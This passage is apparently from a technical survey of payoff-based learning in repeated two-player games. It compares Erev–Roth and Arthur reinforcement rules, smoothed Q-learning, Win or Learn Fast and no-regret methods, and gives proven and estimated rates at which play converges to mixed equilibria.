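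The economist Brian Arthur proposed a closely related rule in 1993. His players also add each payoff to a score, but they then multiply both scores by a common factor so that the total after n rounds is always Cn, for some constant C. The rescaling leaves p unchanged in that round and affects only how much later payoffs count. The learning rate is therefore about 1/(Cn) for both players, whatever they have earned.

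The table follows three rounds of the running game under both rules. The game's matrix entries serve as fixed payoffs, so when A receives 0.6, B receives 0.4. Both players start with a score of 1 for each action, and Arthur's totals go from 2 to 3 to 4.

| Round | Actions (A, B) | Payoffs (A, B) | Erev–Roth (p, q) | Arthur (p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | (0.615, 0.583) | (0.615, 0.583) |
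| 2 | 1, 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | (0.643, 0.438) | (0.639, 0.461) |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | (0.486, 0.424) | (0.522, 0.449) |

In round 3, A's payoff of 0.9 moves p further under Erev–Roth than under Arthur's rule, because A has earned only 0.8 so far and its total going into the round is 2.8 rather than 4. Under Erev–Roth, a player who has earned little learns faster. This difference between the rules determines whether the players reach the mixed equilibrium.

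### Two average motions

Since steps shrink roughly as 1/n, the natural clock is t = ln n, on which each tenfold increase in the number of rounds takes the same time. With a1 and a2 again standing for A's expected payoffs from its two actions, the average motions are

- Arthur: dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2)/C
- Erev–Roth: dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2)/m_A, where m_A = S/n is A's average payoff per round so far

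and likewise for q, with m_B for B. Arthur's rule therefore follows the ordinary replicator equation. Under Erev–Roth each player follows it at a speed of its own, as Mertikopoulos and Sandholm also note.

If A's payoff has been steady for a while, m_A is close to its current expected payoff u_A. Putting u_A in its place gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a1 − a2)/u_A,

known as the payoff-adjusted replicator equation, or the Maynard Smith version, after the biologist John Maynard Smith. In Hopkins and Posch's analysis the average payoffs stay in the system as extra variables, because they lag behind the current ones. Both equations stop at the same points as the ordinary replicator equation. In two-player games a point that is unstable to first order in one is unstable in the other as well, since at a mixed equilibrium the eigenvalues differ only by a positive factor.

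The eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium of a matching-pennies game are therefore still purely imaginary, so the first-order test cannot show whether the players' strategies spiral inwards.

### Arthur's rule keeps cycling

Posch (1994) settled the question for Arthur's rule with C = 1 in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*. He modelled each player as drawing a ball from an urn with balls of two colours, one for each action, and then adding one ball of the drawn colour for each unit of payoff earned.

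The simplest urn of this kind, which Pólya and Eggenberger described in 1923, starts with one black and one white ball and gains one ball of whichever colour is drawn. The share of black balls always converges, but to a random limit that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Early draws largely determine the share, and later draws hardly move it. The players' loop around the mixed equilibrium behaves similarly.

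Posch's argument goes as follows.

1. The average motion leaves H, the quantity that labels the loops, unchanged. Only the squared steps change it on average, by at most a constant times 1/n² per round. The sum of 1/n² is finite, so H converges to a limit with probability one. (Posch uses a version that falls to zero at the edges of the square, but its level curves are the same.)
2. From any interior starting point the players have some chance of reaching any given region of the square, however late in the game. After a late arrival the remaining randomness is too weak to carry H far. So H has a positive chance of ending up in any given interval of its possible values.
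3. If the limit of H is neither its peak nor its value at the edge, the players approach a closed loop and keep going round it. The total angle they turn through grows without limit.

A fixed learning rate fails at the first step. With steps of 1/n, the outward drift after round 1,000 lowers H by less than 0.0005 in total in the running game. For comparison, H on the loop through p = q = 0.5 is 0.129 lower than at the equilibrium.

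Posch's theorem shows only that the cycling has positive probability, so some runs may converge to the equilibrium or to the boundary, though the average motion does not drive them toward either.

These cycles are too slow for many of them to be observed. One circuit near the equilibrium takes 30.4C units of ln n, so at C = 1 each circuit needs about 16 trillion times as many rounds as the players had played when it began. With payoffs ten times as large and the same C, the factor is only about 21. In either case, the latest stretch of play always outweighs everything before it, so Posch did not expect the players' average strategies over time to converge either. He plotted two runs that started exactly at the equilibrium, simulating the first ten million rounds and continuing with the differential equation.

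For games with a strict pure equilibrium, Posch proved that play converges to a pair of pure strategies and that every strict equilibrium has a positive probability of being the limit. He conjectured that the limit is always an equilibrium. The journal version, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (Posch, 1997), reports convergence to the set of Nash equilibria in these games, but the result depends on the size of C.

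### Erev–Roth converges in constant-sum games

In *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, Beggs (2005) proved the opposite result for the rule without rescaling. In a two-player constant-sum game, the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game. If the game is 2x2 and its only equilibrium is mixed, the strategies p and q themselves converge to that equilibrium, without barriers, penalties or any parameter that has to go to zero.

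The reason lies in the different speeds of the two players. Let c be the constant sum of the payoffs, which is 1 in the running game, and let V be A's equilibrium payoff, so that B's is c − V. Write

z = L(p − p_opt)(q − q_opt), with L = d11 + d22 − d12 − d21.

Away from the equilibrium A's expected payoff is u_A = V + z and B's is u_B = c − V − z. Now give the two halves of H different weights:

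H_V = V[p_opt ln p + (1 − p_opt) ln(1 − p)] + (c − V)[q_opt ln q + (1 − q_opt) ln(1 − q)].

Under the ordinary replicator equation the bracket for A changes at the rate −z and the bracket for B at the rate +z. The adjusted equation divides these by u_A and u_B. H_V therefore changes at the rate

−Vz/(V + z) + (c − V)z/(c − V − z) = c·z²/(u_A·u_B),

which is never negative.

When z is positive, A earns more than V, which makes it move slowly, and it is moving away from p_opt. B earns less than its equilibrium payoff and moves quickly towards q_opt. When z is negative, the roles are reversed. In both cases the player moving towards its equilibrium probability is the faster one, so each circuit ends slightly closer to the equilibrium than it began. Under Arthur's rule the players move at the same speed, so the movements towards and away from equilibrium cancel.

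The actual rule divides by average past payoffs instead of current ones, and a lag could in principle undo the effect. It doesn't. Once the starting scores have become negligible, m_A and m_B add up to c. Let y = m_A − V, which follows z with a delay: dy/dt = z − y. Now subtract from H_V the quantity

V ln(V/m_A) + (c − V) ln((c − V)/m_B),

which is zero when both average payoffs are at their equilibrium values and positive otherwise. The difference rises at the rate c·y²/(m_A·m_B). It can stop rising for good only if y stays at zero, which requires z to stay at zero too, and inside the square that happens only at the equilibrium.

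Hopkins and Posch point out that this does not carry over easily to matching-pennies games whose payoffs don't have a constant sum. If A gets an extra 0.3 whenever B plays its first action, the incentives, the equilibrium and the ordinary replicator equation stay the same, because A's choice doesn't affect the bonus. But A's total payoff now varies with q, and so does the speed at which A adjusts. As a result, the player moving toward equilibrium is no longer always the faster one. Hopkins and Posch left this case open in 2003.

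### How slow the convergence is

The inward pull is proportional to z², and z is a product of two displacements, so near the equilibrium the pull is proportional to the fourth power of the distance. The pull from barriers, by contrast, is proportional to the distance itself.

Let D be the gap between the peak of H_V and its current value, which behaves like a squared distance. Averaging the pull over a circuit of the running game, with the lag included, gives

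dD/dt ≈ −0.20D².

At p = q = 0.5 the gap D is 0.065. To halve it, t, which grows like ln n, must increase by about 76, and that takes about 10³³ times as many rounds. Halving the distance itself takes far longer. In the very long run, D falls like 5/ln n.

Each circuit also takes a long time, though less than under Arthur's rule with C = 1. It lasts 15.2 units of t, so it needs about four million times as many rounds as came before it. This estimate linearises the motion and is rough for a loop this wide, but a more accurate one would still give too many rounds to simulate.

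Over five million rounds, the length of the barrier runs that Yazidi and colleagues tabulated, two Erev–Roth players who stood at (0.5, 0.5) after round 1,000 would complete a little over half a circuit, and D would fall by about 10 per cent. Random variation in play has most of its effect early, and after round 1,000 all the remaining noise shifts p by only about 0.02. A simulation would thus show each pair moving slowly along a loop set by its first few hundred rounds, with different pairs on different loops. The rule would appear not to converge, which is a fair description of any run of practical length but isn't evidence against Beggs's theorem.

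Roth and Erev had argued from the start that a learning model's predictions while the learning curve is still flattening may matter more than its limit, because experiments can observe that stage. For *Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth 1998), they gathered every experiment they could find that ran at least a hundred rounds of a game with a unique mixed equilibrium, and added one of their own. Even a one-parameter version of the rule predicted the subjects' choices better than the equilibrium did.

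### Corners that cannot be limits

Steps that shrink also change what happens when a player neglects one of its actions. Suppose A keeps playing one action and earns u each time. How quickly the other action's probability falls depends on the rule:

| Rule | Probability of the neglected action after n rounds | Can A abandon it for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed learning rate θ | shrinks like e^(−θun) | yes |
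| Arthur | shrinks like n^(−u/C) | only if u is greater than C |
| Erev–Roth | shrinks like 1/n | no |

As under reward-inaction, A may never try the neglected action again if the probabilities of playing it in each future round add up to a finite number. Under Erev–Roth learning, the probability of playing an action in round n falls no faster than a constant times 1/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so an Erev–Roth player tries every action infinitely often.

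Hopkins and Posch illustrate the difference with a game in which one action pays 2 and the other pays 1, whatever the opponent does. Under Arthur's rule with C below 1, the players have a positive chance of converging to a corner where at least one player always plays the worse action. They credit this result to Posch's 1997 paper, which also shows that it cannot happen in any 2x2 game if C exceeds every payoff. All payoffs in the running game are below 1, so C = 1 meets this condition.

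For Erev–Roth they proved a general theorem. If all starting scores are positive, the strategies have probability zero of converging to

- any stationary point that is not a Nash equilibrium, or
- any Nash equilibrium that is unstable to first order under the adjusted equation. In two-player games the ordinary replicator equation gives the same verdict.

The proof for the corners must show both that the player tries the better action infinitely often and that the action's probability recovers. Near a wrong corner, the better action earns more than the player's average, and once its score is large enough, the expected reciprocal of its probability falls from round to round. A positive quantity that falls on average converges to a finite limit, so the probability cannot go to zero.

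Earlier proofs of parts of this conclusion relied on Robin Pemantle's theorem that a random process does not converge to an unstable point. The theorem requires noise in every direction around the point, but at a corner a player uses only one action and the noise disappears. Hopkins and Posch concluded that the results were correct despite the faulty proofs.

In the running game the theorem rules out all four corners. In a coordination game it also rules out the mixed equilibrium, and Hopkins and Posch show that play converges to one of the pure equilibria with probability one. Which one it reaches depends on chance in the early rounds. Ianni (2002) proved in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice* that, near a strict equilibrium, the probability that a run stays close to the replicator path for ever approaches one as the starting point of the comparison moves later. If a pair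 of players has small starting scores, chance can still push them towards the other equilibrium in the first few rounds.

Shrinking steps slow convergence even at a pure equilibrium. After n rounds, the probability of the worse action falls like n^(−g/a), where a is the equilibrium payoff and g is the payoff gap. For A in the dominance-type game D1, with a = 0.6 and g = 0.25, n must grow about fivefold to halve this probability. In D2, with a = 0.7 and g = 0.1, n must grow by a factor of 128. Reward-inaction with a fixed θ needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each halving.

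A player with a long history also reacts slowly if the game changes, because new payoffs must first outweigh the accumulated ones. Chasparis accepts that urn-type rules avoid corners that are not equilibria, but argues that their shrinking steps make them much less applicable, and proposes trembles with a fixed step instead.

### Experimentation and forgetting

Roth and Erev themselves tried three modifications of their rule, and with two actions each turns out to be a relative of something familiar.

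Under "experimentation", part of each payoff goes to the actions next to the one played. With two actions, a share ε/2 goes to the other action, where ε is now their experimentation parameter and not the penalty ratio. Action 1 with payoff x then moves p to

p + [x/(S + x)](1 − ε/2 − p).

This is the barrier rule for graded payoffs with p_min = ε/2 and a shrinking learning rate, and it has the same offset stationary point. At ε = 0.05, one of the values Roth and Erev used, p settles about 0.03 below p_opt in the running game. But the inward pull no longer fades near the centre. Convergence is still slow, since a displacement halves only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of roughly 36,000. Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, reports that Ed Hopkins proved in 2002 that, with experimentation, play in any 2x2 game with a unique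 mixed equilibrium converges to a nearby point, which is the equilibrium itself only if both players mix evenly.

"Forgetting" multiplies both scores by slightly less than one after each round. With a factor of 0.999, their total levels off at about a thousand times the average payoff. In the running game, this is equivalent to a fixed θ of about 0.002, so forgetting alone brings back the outward drift and, eventually, lock-in. The third modification sets any probability below a cutoff to zero. Roth and Erev, who use a cutoff of 0.01 in their simulations, acknowledge that a worse action can then permanently eliminate a better one.

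### When players also see what they missed

More information does not necessarily help this kind of learner. Funai studied players who see, after each round, what their other action would have earned. They also add that forgone payoff, multiplied by a discount factor δ between zero and one, to the other action's score.

If δ is close to one, play in many games converges with probability one to a point where each action's probability is proportional to the average payoff added to its score. With no discounting, the condition in the running game is p = a1/(a1 + a2), and likewise for B. The solution is about (0.425, 0.578), far from the equilibrium at (0.579, 0.737). At the solution, A's second action yields 0.58 and its first only 0.43, but A still plays the first in 42 per cent of rounds because that action's score keeps growing whether A plays it or not.

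Funai shows that such a point is a Nash equilibrium only if every player uses all its actions equally often. Ordinary matching pennies meets this condition, as does a coordination game in which both players earn 2 when they match and 1 when they don't. In the coordination game, if δ is above about 0.65, the players converge to the mixed equilibrium, where each earns 1.5 on average. Under the original rule, which ignores forgone payoffs, they would reach a pure equilibrium and earn 2.

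## Other payoff-only rules and the limits on all of them

Erev–Roth players reach the mixed equilibrium because the player heading back towards its equilibrium probability moves faster than the other. Other rules create a pull towards equilibrium by design. In one, each player estimates what its actions earn and chooses from the estimates with some randomness. In another, a player learns faster when it is doing badly. Under any rule, a player that sees only its own payoffs learns little from an opponent that is already close to equilibrium, which limits how quickly the pair can converge.

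### Choosing from estimated payoffs

Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, studied players who keep an estimate of what each action pays. Call A's estimates Q1 and Q2 (they have nothing to do with B's probability q). A turns them into a probability by the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(Q1 − Q2)/κ)).

The constant κ is called the temperature. If it is small, A nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate, and if it is large, A chooses almost evenly. After a payoff u, only the estimate for the action just played changes:

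- after action 1: Q1 becomes Q1 + (α/p)(u − Q1)
- after action 2: Q2 becomes Q2 + (α/(1 − p))(u − Q2)

The step size α shrinks over the course of the game, for example in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

Suppose κ = 0.1, α = 0.01, Q1 = 0.5 and Q2 = 0.45, so p = 0.622. If A plays action 2 and wins, Q2 rises to 0.465 and p falls to 0.588. If it loses instead, Q2 falls to 0.438 and p rises to 0.650.

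Dividing the step by the action's probability makes up for how seldom A tries a neglected action. On average, both estimates then move towards the current payoffs a1 and a2 at the same rate. Let one unit of time be 1/α rounds, and let x be Q1 − Q2. The average motion is

dx/dt = (a1 − a2) − x,

and B's difference y follows the same equation with its own payoffs. The payoff term makes the players circle, as before. The new term, −x, pulls A's estimates together and so pulls p towards one half, much as mutation does.

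For small κ, the eigenvalues in the running game are about −1 ± 0.21i/κ, so the circling dies out. At κ = 0.01 the players make about 3.3 turns while a displacement shrinks by a factor of e, the same number as with barriers at p_min = 0.01. They spiral in from any starting point because the −x and −y terms shrink every region of the (x, y) plane at a constant rate, which rules out closed loops, and a matching-pennies game has only one stationary point.

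That point is a Nash distribution, in which each player's strategy is a smoothed best response to the other's. To first order, it differs from the Nash equilibrium by −1.08κ in p and +0.34κ in q. At the equilibrium of the running game, both of A's actions are worth 0.4947. Equal estimates would make A play p = 0.5, but the equilibrium requires p = 0.5789. Leslie and Collins conclude that learners who choose from value estimates cannot generally play a Nash equilibrium.

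| Temperature κ | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.530 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.727 |
| 0.01 | 0.568 | 0.740 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.737 |

Leslie and Collins proved that the strategies converge to a Nash distribution with probability one in two-player zero-sum games and in games where both players receive the same payoff. *Reinforcement learning in games* (Leslie, 2004) gives the zero-sum proof for any number of actions. Some pairs of estimates are not consistent with any opponent strategy. In the running game, for instance, no value of q makes both of A's actions worth 0.9. Consistent estimates follow a motion already known to converge, and all others are drawn towards the consistent ones.

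The proof assumes that the estimates stay bounded, but they may not when a player divides by a small probability. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) points out that limiting each step to at most one is enough, because every new estimate is then a weighted average of the old one and the payoff.

In a coordination game, the mixed equilibrium is unstable when the temperature κ is low. If the players win with probability 0.8 when they match and 0.2 otherwise, they move away from (0.5, 0.5) whenever κ is below 0.3.

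Unequal learning rates can help in harder games. Mutation failed in three-player matching pennies, but Leslie proved that players converge to the Nash distribution in that game under a related rule, in which each player's learning rate shrinks at a different speed. The slowest learner then faces opponents who have already adjusted to it.

Later papers bound the speed of convergence. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) adds a second layer of smoothing, in which each player moves its strategy only part of the way towards the smoothed choice. The gap, meaning what the players could gain by switching strategies, then falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds until it reaches a level set by the temperature. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds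 needed for a gap of ε grows as a power of 1/ε, without any exploration beyond what smoothing provides. The remaining bias matters here because converging quickly to a displaced point is easier than converging to the equilibrium.

### Learning faster when losing

A simpler learner moves p in proportion to a1 − a2, the payoff advantage of its first action, without the factor p(1 − p). This is gradient ascent, since a1 − a2 is the slope of A's payoff in p. In a zero-sum game of matching-pennies type, the average motion follows a circle around the equilibrium until it meets the edge of the square.

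Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, stopped the circling with a principle they called "Win or Learn Fast". A compares its current payoff with what p_opt would earn against the same q. If A earns less, it is losing and uses a large learning rate, η_lose. Otherwise it uses a smaller one, η_win.

A's payoff exceeds what p_opt would earn by L(p − p_opt)(q − q_opt). A is winning when this difference is positive, and the payoff slope then pushes p further from p_opt. A winning player is therefore always moving away from its own equilibrium probability. In a matching-pennies game exactly one player is winning at any moment, so the player moving away from its equilibrium probability learns slowly and the player moving towards its own learns fast, as under Erev–Roth.

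Each quarter turn multiplies the displacement by √(η_win/η_lose). With η_lose twice η_win, a pair in the running game that starts at q = 0.937 moves as follows:

| Quarter turn | Winning player | (p, q) at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.579, 0.937) |
| 1 | A | (0.720, 0.737) |
| 2 | B | (0.579, 0.637) |
| 3 | A | (0.508, 0.737) |
| 4 | B | (0.579, 0.787) |

A full turn cuts the displacement from 0.2 to 0.05. There is no offset because the rule changes only speeds, so the point where both slopes are zero does not move.

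Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, again prove convergence for a restricted class of repeated matrix games when both players use the rule, but the players need more information than their own payoffs. The proof treats the steps as infinitely small and gives each player the exact slope of its payoff. Each player must also know its own equilibrium strategy. Abdallah and Lesser (2014), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, object that knowing this strategy amounts to knowing the game. A's p_opt depends on B's payoffs, so a jammer would have to learn those payoffs from the transmitter.

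Bowling and Veloso's practical version, which uses only payoffs, replaces p_opt with the average of the player's own past strategies. This is a sensible substitute because p does average p_opt on a closed loop, but the proof no longer applies. Bauer and colleagues found that this rule, among others, converged in matching pennies and failed in a nine-action game. Abdallah and Lesser report that it also fails in the "tricky" game, a 2x2 game with payoffs R = (0, 3; 1, 2) and C = (3, 2; 0, 1) and its only equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5). Their own payoff-only rule converged there in experiments, but it has no convergence proof either, because they could not solve its differential equations by hand and solved them numerically instead.

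### Averages and regret

No-regret rules, studied in a different literature, require less of the players and have a firmer guarantee. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks to zero whatever the opponent does.

If both players of a zero-sum game use such rules, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Suppose that after t rounds A has earned u per round, that the regrets per round are r_A and r_B, and that the average strategies are p̄ and q̄. No action of A's would have earned more than u + r_A against q̄, because of A's small regret. Because of B's, no action of B's would have held A below u − r_B against p̄. At (p̄, q̄) the two players together can therefore gain at most r_A + r_B by switching. (Chance in the drawn actions adds an error of order 1/√t.)

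The argument does not limit the current strategies, which can keep swinging widely, as the loops of the replicator equation show. Along the average motion, ln p grows at the rate of action 1's advantage over A's current payoff. The total extra payoff A would have earned by always playing action 1, with time measured in τ, is therefore the change in ln p. Starting from p = 0.5, that is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, and the same limit holds for action 2. After 3,000 units of τ the average regret is below 0.0003, but p is still swinging between 0.33 and 0.80. Regret can be much larger in an actual reward-inaction run. If A locks in action 2 and B settles on action 1, A's regret grows by 0.25 per round forever.

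Payoff-only players can also achieve low regret. The standard method, EXP3, divides each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it, and Fiegel and colleagues note that a variant brings the average strategies within order t^(−1/2) of equilibrium, up to logarithmic factors. That is enough when only the total payoff over many rounds matters, but a transmitter facing a jammer that can detect its current strategy needs that strategy, not just the average, to be close to equilibrium.

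### Low regret against convergence

Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, proved that for a wide class of rules low regret and convergence cannot go together. Their theorem concerns 2x2 "competitive" games, which are those of matching-pennies type. Both players must satisfy three conditions:

- Regret after t rounds is at most of order √t against any opponent, the best possible growth.
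- The current strategy depends only on the round number and on how often the opponent has played each action.
- A higher frequency of the opponent's first action never moves the strategy in both directions within one round. The direction may change from round to round.

Under these conditions, the pair of current strategies cannot converge to the equilibrium with probability one. Multiplicative weights, the best-known no-regret rule, and the wider family called online mirror descent both meet the conditions. The theorem extends to "optimistic" rules, which give recent rounds extra weight, and to many rules with adaptive step sizes.

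In the proof, B plays q_opt for a long time and then switches to its first action. Before the switch, A earns the value of the game whatever it does, so it builds up no lead. After the switch, A's regret grows each round it stays at p_opt, so to keep its regret of order √t it must react within a number of rounds proportional to √t. Those rounds change B's overall frequency by only about 1/√t, so a low-regret player must move p by a fixed amount in response to a tiny change in frequency.

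Chance produces changes of the same size. Even if B plays q_opt in every round, the frequency of its first action keeps straying from 0.7368 by about 0.44/√t in the running game. Under multiplicative weights with step size 1/√t, A's probability is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.95√t(f − q_opt))),

where f is that frequency. The two square roots cancel, so the exponent has a standard deviation of 0.42 however long the game has lasted. At any late round there is about one chance in three that p lies outside the range from 0.40 to 0.60.

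When both players learn, the argument is by contradiction. If q converged to q_opt, B's actions would still be random enough for a central limit theorem to apply, so B's frequency would fluctuate as before and p could not converge.

Optimistic multiplicative weights converges when each player sees the opponent's exact probabilities, according to earlier work that Muthukumar and colleagues cite. In their own simulations of matching pennies, which ran for 100 million rounds, it did not converge when the players saw only each other's actions.

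The automata with a fixed learning rate don't contradict the theorem, because they never converge in its sense. They stay near a point slightly displaced from the equilibrium. They also don't have low regret. With barriers at p_min = 0.01, A plays the worse action in at least one round in a hundred on average, so against a B that always plays its first action it loses at least 0.0025 wins per round on average. After 100 million rounds the loss is at least 250,000 wins, while √t is 10,000.

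Erev–Roth players do converge, by Beggs's theorem, and the theorem of Muthukumar and colleagues does not cover them for a different reason. Each reward late in the game moves p by an amount of order 1/t, so √t rounds of one-sided play hardly change it, and the players' regret cannot stay of order √t. Muthukumar and colleagues' theorem also formally excludes payoff-only rules, because it assumes that players observe the opponent's actions and ignore their own. The paper mentions that Foster and Hart's "smoothly calibrated" strategies converge, but these have a weaker guarantee than no regret and are impractical in large games. Muthukumar and colleagues conjecture that their third condition is unnecessary.

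In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved more generally that no smooth adjustment process converges to equilibrium in every game if each player's adjustment depends on current play and its own payoffs but not on the other players' payoffs.

### How fast current strategies can converge

The convergence results for automata establish where the players end up as their parameters shrink, but not how fast they get there. In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first rate for current strategies when players see only their own payoffs. The gap, which is the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies, falls at least as fast as t^(−1/8) with high probability. According to Fiegel and colleagues, the same work gives t^(−1/6) in expectation. At t^(−1/8), ignoring constants,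 reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10^16 rounds.

The best lower bound then known was t^(−1/2), borrowed from the problem of a single gambler at a row of slot machines. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel and colleagues raised it with a family of 2x2 games. A loses with these probabilities:

| | B plays action 1 | B plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays action 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| A plays action 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

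B's equilibrium strategy is q = 0.5 whatever ε is. A's is p = 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.515 for ε = 0.01 and 0.485 for ε = −0.01, so A has to find out which game it is playing.

If B plays exactly 0.5, both of A's actions lose half the time in both games, so A cannot tell the games apart from its payoffs. If B's probability differs from 0.5 by δ, the loss rate of A's first action differs by 4δε between the two games, and A needs about 1/(δε)² rounds to detect this. With ε = 0.01, the difference is 0.016 when B plays q = 0.9 and 0.0004 when B plays q = 0.51, so A needs 1,600 times as many rounds in the second case.

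To guarantee convergence, B must be close to 0.5, with δ no larger than the pair's target accuracy ε. Setting δ equal to ε gives 1/ε⁴ rounds, so the gap cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than t^(−1/4). If δ could be chosen freely, the rate would be t^(−1/2).

The t^(−1/4) bound is for the root-mean-square gap. For the mean gap the bound is t^(−1/3), because rare large deviations, which give the players a lot of information, count for less in a mean than in a mean square. One algorithm in the 2025 paper uses this by having both players explore in a shrinking fraction of rounds and play their best current estimate in the others.

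The first algorithm reaches the optimal rates up to logarithms, but the players have to share a random number at the start so that they explore together. A second algorithm doesn't need the shared number but requires the length of the game in advance. The log-barrier rule of 2026 needs neither, which settled a question the 2025 paper had left open.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) treats these exponents as the established optimum and studies what changes when players also see each other's actions. A can then estimate each cell of the matrix separately, even when B plays close to equilibrium. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) cites a high-probability rate of t^(−1/2) in this setting, and *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026)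 also attributes the faster rates to the extra observation.

| What each player sees | What converges | Best proven rate | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | average strategies | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoffs | current strategies, mean gap | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Own payoffs | current strategies, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
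| Own payoffs and opponent's actions | current strategies, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

### Comparing the bound with the automata

The barrier rule needs an estimated δ^(−4) rounds to reach a typical error of δ, which is equivalent to an error of order t^(−1/4) after t rounds. Both figures are root mean squares, and the gap is proportional to the error, so the two exponents can be compared directly. Smoothed Q-learning also needs about δ^(−4) rounds. Its offset is proportional to κ and its scatter to √α/κ, so an error of δ requires κ of order δ and α of order δ⁴, and the players need about 1/α rounds to settle.

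The bound and the estimate agree in the exponent but not in the constant. After 100 million rounds, the theorem rules out guaranteeing a gap below about 0.00004, whereas a barrier pair tuned to δ = 0.01 in the running game has a gap of around 0.01. The bound applies to guarantees that must hold across a family of games the players cannot tell apart, while the estimate is for one game, with θ and p_min chosen by someone who knows it.

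The bound also assumes that the strategies stay close to equilibrium throughout. If players needed to be accurate only after an agreed number of rounds, they could run a no-regret rule for the first half of those rounds and then switch to their average strategies, with an error of order t^(−1/2).

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a pair of automata, even though the automata's estimated speed has the same exponent. To keep the players from communicating, it assumes that nobody observes B's actions, including B. Fiegel and colleagues call this reasonable because B's equilibrium strategy is the same in every game of the family, so B has nothing to learn. But an automaton in B's place updates on its own actions. If A's p is wrong, q drifts away from 0.5, and A's payoffs then contain information about B's past observations. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that players could in principle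 pass information this way.
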